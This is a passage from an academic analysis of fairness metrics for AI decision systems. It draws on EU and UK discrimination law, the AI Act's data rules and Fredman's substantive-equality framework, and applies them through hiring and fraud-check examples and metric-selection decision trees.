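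The same problem would arise with AI scores. In an earlier example, a firm rejected group A applicants who scored 57 but accepted group B applicants with the same score. It could not defend this by declaring everyone between 55 and 60 equal, unless evidence showed that the differences in score meant little. With that evidence, the firm could use the tie-break for some of those applicants, but a permanently lower threshold for group B would look like the automatic preference that these rules forbid. The firm could avoid this problem by changing a faulty feature for everyone.

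### Duties to check and the use of sensitive data

Public bodies in Britain must meet the "due regard" duty in section 149 of the Equality Act even if no one has sued them. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty in using live facial recognition because the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the training data secret. The court did not find that the software was biased. A public body can therefore breach the duty by failing to measure bias, even if its results turn out to be equal. The duty does not require equal results.

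Comparing outcomes between groups requires data on who belongs to each group, which European privacy law restricts. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation treats ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation as specially sensitive, but not sex or age, so a firm can usually compare men with women more easily than one ethnic group with another. Britain has an exception for equality monitoring, but an organisation may not use it to make decisions about a particular person. An employer could therefore use data collected under the exception to calculate selection rates for ethnic groups, but not to give an individual applicant a different threshold.

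The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, creates a similar exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include many used for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. These providers must examine their training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct such bias, and if synthetic or anonymous data would not work. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The Act does not name a fairness metric or set an acceptable gap between groups.

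As passed, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for hiring, credit and benefits systems, and allowing deployers, as well as providers, to use sensitive data. Deployers should check the current text of the Act before relying on the 2026 date. The proposed delay would not affect the older bans on direct and indirect discrimination, which already apply to decisions made with AI.

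### Whether EU law requires outcome-based metrics

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU law favours metrics that can reveal a disparity even when a model reproduces its labels perfectly. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), Hilde Weerts, Raphaële Xenidis and co-authors doubt that judges' reasoning translates into a choice of metric, because judges have to decide case by case whom to compare, whether a disadvantage is serious enough and whether the aim justifies it.

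Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2022) that lawyers have been too quick to treat algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. If a model relies on a feature that is inseparable from a protected characteristic, the result may be direct discrimination, which the employer usually cannot justify, however well the model predicts. A court would then have to examine which features the model uses, and a small gap in selection rates would be no defence.

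Wachter and colleagues argue convincingly about detection, because a claim of indirect discrimination starts with who is at a disadvantage. Their argument gives weaker support for requiring a deployer to equalise the results, because *Kalanke* and *Abrahamsson* limit how an employer may remove a disparity. If the hiring firm operated in Germany, it would have good reason to report the gap between 45% and 31% and to look for the criteria causing it, but it could break the law by closing the gap with a separate threshold for group B.

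## Whether the four dimensions can decide between metrics

An employer that finds a gap between groups must choose how to respond, and Fredman's framework helps with that choice only if applying it makes some responses look better than others. We can test this with the earlier hiring example, in which the screener fills 760 jobs with 450 of the 1,000 applicants from group A and 310 of the 1,000 from group B. Fredman's first aim applies only to disadvantaged groups, so we also assume that employers have long kept people in group B out of this kind of work.

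### Four responses to a gap in hiring

The firm could leave the screener as it is. It could set separate thresholds and select 380 people from each group. It could retrain the model on a better label, such as graded work samples instead of managers' ratings. Or it could drop a requirement that many B applicants cannot meet, such as a certificate, and teach recruits the skill after hiring them.

The effects of retraining and of new criteria both depend on assumptions. If managers wrongly marked 200 capable people in B as unqualified, a model retrained on correct labels would select about 380 people from each group, provided it is equally accurate for both. If instead the old labels are correct and training would enable another 100 people in B to do the job, B would get about 345 of the 760 jobs under new criteria with one threshold for everyone.

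In the table, "measured" marks what the firm could count in its records or in a trial on past applicants. "Assumed" marks what depends on a fact the firm has not checked. "Judgement" marks what people could still dispute even if they agreed on all the facts.

| Response | Redress disadvantage | Counter stigma and stereotyping | Enhance voice | Accommodate difference and change structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
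| Leave the screener | 310 jobs for B (measured) | Any bias in the ratings continues (assumed) | Applicants have no say (measured) | No criterion changes (measured) |
| Separate thresholds | 380 jobs for B (measured) | Colleagues may doubt everyone hired from B (assumed) | More B staff, who may or may not gain influence (judgement) | No criterion changes (measured) |
| Better label | 380 jobs for B if managers mislabelled 200 people, 310 if they mislabelled nobody (assumed) | Ends a false verdict on capable people, if there was one (assumed) | Good if B staff help design the work samples (judgement) | The job stays the same, but the firm has checked what it rewards (judgement) |
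| New criteria and training | About 345 jobs for B (assumed) | Nobody needs special treatment (judgement) | Good if people from B help choose what changes (judgement) | The firm adapts to people it used to exclude (judgement) |

All the measured entries are for leaving the screener as it is or changing its thresholds. A firm can easily try new thresholds on old applications, but it cannot use them to learn how people would perform in a redesigned job. An auditor who trusted only measured entries would never consider the two responses Fredman would probably prefer.

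Experience with quotas suggests that separate thresholds could do better than the table implies. In *Action Travail des Femmes* (1987), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order that Canadian National Railway hire one woman in every four new recruits for certain blue-collar jobs, until women held 13% of them. Fredman sees gains on three dimensions. Women got the jobs, they could show they were able to do work such as signalling, and there would eventually be enough of them that managers would have to take their concerns seriously. She thinks structural change is the hardest to achieve this way, because newcomers may hide their views to stay.

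One response is clearly better than another if it does at least as well on all four dimensions and better on at least one. By this rule, the firm should not keep the screener without checking its labels. If managers mislabelled people, a better label gives B more jobs and corrects a false judgement, and nothing gets worse on the other dimensions. If they did not, the firm has paid for a study and B is no worse off. The framework also rules out levelling down, which here would mean closing the gap by hiring only 310 people from A. European judges take a similar view. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) cites *Cresco* (2019), in which a private employer had to extend a religious holiday benefit to the workers who lacked it, and could not restore equality by withdrawing it from those who had it.

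If managers did mislabel the 200, the better label also ranks above separate thresholds. Both give B 380 jobs, but with the better label about 355 of those hired would be capable, compared with about 301 with separate thresholds alone. The better label also avoids most of the legal problems with group thresholds.

If the labels are sound, the framework does not settle what to do. Separate thresholds give B about 35 more jobs than new criteria do, but new criteria change the institution and carry less risk of stigma. The firm could compromise by changing the criteria and then reconsidering the remaining gap, but Fredman gives no figure for how large it may be.

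The exercise therefore helps the firm choose a metric only indirectly. The firm should not rely on equal true positive rates until it has checked its labels. After that check, the metric helps show whether capable people in each group have the same chance.

### When being selected is the harm

When a system selects claims for fraud checks, honest claimants who are flagged lose the most from its mistakes. Suppose an office receives 1,000 claims each from groups C and D, of which 100 from C and 200 from D are faulty. Suppose also that two systems each catch 80% of the faulty claims and flag about 240 honest people in total.

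| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal precision** | | |
| Honest people flagged | 80 | 160 |
| Share of flagged people who are honest | 50% | 50% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 8.9% | 20% |
| **Equal false positive rates** | | |
| Honest people flagged | 126 | 112 |
| Share of flagged people who are honest | 61% | 41% |
| Share of honest people flagged | 14% | 14% |

If D is the disadvantaged group, Fredman's first two aims favour equal false positive rates, because under equal precision an honest person in D is more than twice as likely to come under suspicion as an honest person in C. Demographic parity is a poor target here because the office could reach it by checking more people in C, which would help nobody in D.

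The four responses are easier to rank here than in hiring, because the firm had only 760 jobs to give, while the office can spare one person a check without checking someone else. Leaving the system alone keeps the burden on honest people in D, and separate thresholds move some of it to C. A better label could distinguish fraud from honest mistakes, so that the office stops treating both as suspicious. Changing the procedure, with a shorter form and a phone call before any investigation, would help honest people in both groups. The office would still have to catch enough fraud.

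Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against treating equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to doubt the measure is that the rates can differ even if an office applies a single threshold to accurate scores, because more honest people in one group may have files that resemble faulty ones. This is a good defence of the model but a weaker defence of the office, since the honest people in that group still have to undergo the checks.

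The suitable metric also varies among systems that offer a benefit. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* recommends focusing on the error that most affects people's welfare. In lending, that may be approving a loan someone cannot repay, which favours equal false positive rates. In diagnosing lung cancer, it is more likely to be a missed case, which favours equal false negative rates. In other systems, neither error clearly matters more. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a system that predicts which students will succeed, so that advisers can help the rest. If it wrongly predicts that a struggling student will succeed, the student never comes to an adviser's attention. If it wrongly flags a successful student, that student takes up a scarce appointment and may feel stigmatised.

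### Objections to using the framework this way

Fredman does not rank the four aims, so two auditors can agree on every fact in the hiring table, including that the labels are sound, and still recommend different things without misapplying the framework. An auditor who thinks jobs matter most might recommend separate thresholds, while one who cares more about stigma and structure might recommend new criteria.

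She accepts that the framework does not resolve every conflict. Albertyn and Fredman consider it an advantage that judges can openly discuss tensions between the dimensions. Both auditors would reject levelling down and insist on checking the labels, but they still disagree about whether 35 more jobs now are worth more than a different job.

Numerical weights would not end that argument. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* describes a method by Michele Loi and Markus Christen that scores models on six moral principles and weights each score by how likely the principle is to be true. The method has no clear rules for setting the scores or the weights. Fredman's framework should be enough for a firm that wants to improve its system, but not for a regulator who has to tell firms in advance what is required.

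A second worry is that scoring voice or structural change would invite box-ticking. MacKinnon's reply to Fredman implies that a firm could raise every score without changing who holds power. Something similar has happened with tests of bias in language models. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models now give neutral answers to two widely cited tests that ask about stereotypes directly. On one, the median model answered "equal" 98% of the time. The same models still showed gender bias on eight other tests.

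The best protection is to record evidence instead of a score, such as the welfare recipients' objection that Amsterdam overruled when it piloted Smart Check. In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green declines to turn substantive equality into a mathematical model because he thinks doing so would keep attention on the model instead of its surroundings. An auditor who records evidence instead of a score cannot compare firms as easily.

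Applying the framework also requires agreement on which groups are disadvantaged. South Africa's prison service set staffing targets that matched the national population, including 79.3% for African people and 8.8% for coloured people, the official term there for a group largely of mixed ancestry. It then refused to appoint some coloured applicants in the Western Cape because coloured staff were already over-represented at the job levels they applied for. The Constitutional Court accepted that an employer could in principle turn down applicants from an over-represented group, even one that apartheid had also disadvantaged. But it ruled against the prison service for ignoring the population of the Western Cape, where many coloured people live.

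Fredman thinks population figures alone are too rigid, and wants employers to consider economic position as well as race or sex. Indian courts do something similar when they exclude the "creamy layer", the better-off members of some disadvantaged groups, from reserved places. European law offers another way to test a claim of disadvantage. In *YS v NK* (2020), which Weerts and colleagues discuss, a cut to large pensions may have affected more men than women. The court's adviser reasoned that any such effect would come from men's higher pay and over-representation in management, so the cut would not deepen an existing inequality. Fredman could use the same reasoning to set aside some claims, but it would not help her rank two disadvantaged groups, and she offers no measure for doing so.

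Finally, Fredman developed the framework to judge laws and public policies, and a private firm has less power and fewer duties than a government. Her later article extends the framework to "actions, practices or institutions" and applies the four aims to hiring. *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* similarly defends extending Rawls's principles to companies, arguing that companies affect how society is structured and that a just society is impossible if only governments follow those principles. This argument is convincing for the criteria and working conditions that a firm controls, but less so for participation. Citizens have a claim to help make the laws they live under, and it is not obvious that job applicants have an equal claim to help design a company's screener.

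### Decision trees for choosing a metric

Some researchers have tried to avoid this open-endedness with decision trees, in which a developer answers a series of questions to arrive at one metric. *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents one called the Fairness Compass. Its questions include whether the organisation has a policy of boosting an underprivileged group, whether the groups' base rates are or should be equal, and whether the labels are reliable. If the labels are reliable, the developer then decides whether fairness depends more on precision or on the true positive rate. Ruf and Detyniecki suggest precision when a positive prediction leads to punishment and the true positive rate when it leads to help.

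The City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) recommends a different decision tree, from the developers of a toolkit for bias audits. The toolkit's paper, *Aequitas* (2018), distinguishes punitive from assistive systems, and *Bring Your Own Prompts* (2024) applies the same distinction to language models. In the tree Amsterdam recommends, developers first decide whether they care about representation or errors. If they care about errors, they then decide whether they trust the labels, whether the system punishes or assists, and whose risk of a mistake matters most.

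| Case | Fairness Compass | Amsterdam's tree |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, with a policy of proportional representation | Demographic parity | Demographic parity |
| Hiring, with no such policy, a concern about errors and labels nobody trusts | Demographic parity or a variant of it | Counterfactual fairness |
| Fraud checks, with trusted labels | Usually equal precision | One of three metrics based on false positives |

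Counterfactual fairness requires that, according to a model of cause and effect, a person would have received the same decision if they had belonged to another group. A developer who distrusts a given set of labels could end up with quite different metrics depending on which decision tree they follow.

The same tree can also give two answers, as *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* shows by applying the Compass to a bank. If the bank says it has a policy of widening access to credit, the tree leads to demographic parity, although that can lead to harmful loans. If the bank says it has no such policy and worries most about false positives, the tree leads to equal false positive rates. Ruf and Detyniecki accept that other answers are possible in their own insurance fraud example, and say the Compass is meant to assist a decision, not impose one.

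In Amsterdam's tree, the three metrics for punitive systems correspond to the risk for everyone, the risk for people who face a check and the risk for people who did nothing wrong. The city used the first for Smart Check. The handbook also advises that developers can generally trust the labels in most datasets. This advice is too optimistic for hiring, where the label is often a manager's opinion.

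The main benefit of a tree is that it leaves a record of the answers, as *Explaining how your AI system is fair* (2021) argues. The paper also assumes that the field will eventually accept a common tree. Weerts and colleagues doubt that a tree could ever represent discrimination law. Judges decide case by case, rarely rely on statistics, and reinterpret the law as society changes. The law also has several purposes, including recognising past injustice, redistributing opportunities and giving people access to institutions, and these can require different kinds of equality. No metric or threshold can therefore prove compliance. Weerts and colleagues want developers to explain why a particular distribution of benefits and burdens is right, and who should bear the burden of inequality.

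This criticism is less serious for Fredman's framework, because Fredman never claimed it would provide a metric. But a developer still has to set a threshold, and advice to reflect on the harms of inequality won't produce one. The two approaches work better together, because a decision tree identifies the choices and the four dimensions give reasons for making them. In the fraud example, concern about stigma is a reason to prioritize the people who did nothing wrong.

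*Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* proposes a Rawlsian rule that gives developers clearer instructions than Fredman's four dimensions do. The rule is to choose whatever leaves the worst-off group best off in absolute terms. For hiring and education, which give access to positions in society, the paper instead recommends some form of demographic parity while opportunities remain unequal. However, developers would need to estimate long-term effects on welfare, which they rarely know, and the rule does not cover voice separately.

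### Whether people who use these aids agree

A direct test would be to give several auditors the same system and the same aid, then compare their recommendations. No published study appears to have done this for Fredman's framework or for either tree. The closest evidence comes from people who chose metrics with the help of explanatory software.

Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2024), in *EARN Fairness*, explained eight metrics to 18 people with no background in AI, using a model that rates borrowers. Each person picked three favourites and gave reasons. The participants disagreed at first, and small teams then negotiated a shared choice. Luo and colleagues cite earlier research on loans in which data scientists preferred to compare groups while lending experts focused on individuals, so an auditor's profession may affect which metric is chosen.

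People may not apply one metric consistently. In *I think this is fair* (2025), 26 participants matched metrics to features such as age or sex, and only six used the same metric, or combination of metrics, throughout. None of them chose demographic parity, although Amsterdam's handbook describes it as the metric closest to how people see fairness. *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), a survey in several countries, found no significant difference between men and women in their choice of metric, but the link between ethnicity and choice varied by country.

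Some of this disagreement may come from misunderstanding. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, tested a fairness tool with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers. They concluded that non-experts could use it to identify biases, but that such tools should check users' understanding before those users make higher-stakes decisions.

Even auditors who share an idea of fairness could disagree because they use different tests. Guey and colleagues compared how eight tests of gender bias ranked nine leading models. Agreement between the tests was 0.07 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), which is no better than chance. Six of the tests also agreed poorly (0.11) on the ranking of six weaker models that differed more in ability, which suggests that the tests measure different things. The sample was too small to rule out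 weak agreement. The tests also disagreed about the direction of bias. Models mostly favoured women in tests that forced a choice between candidates, but mostly reproduced stereotypes in tests based on free writing. A study of whether auditors disagree about fairness would therefore have to give them all the same test results, because otherwise their disagreement could come from having measured different things.
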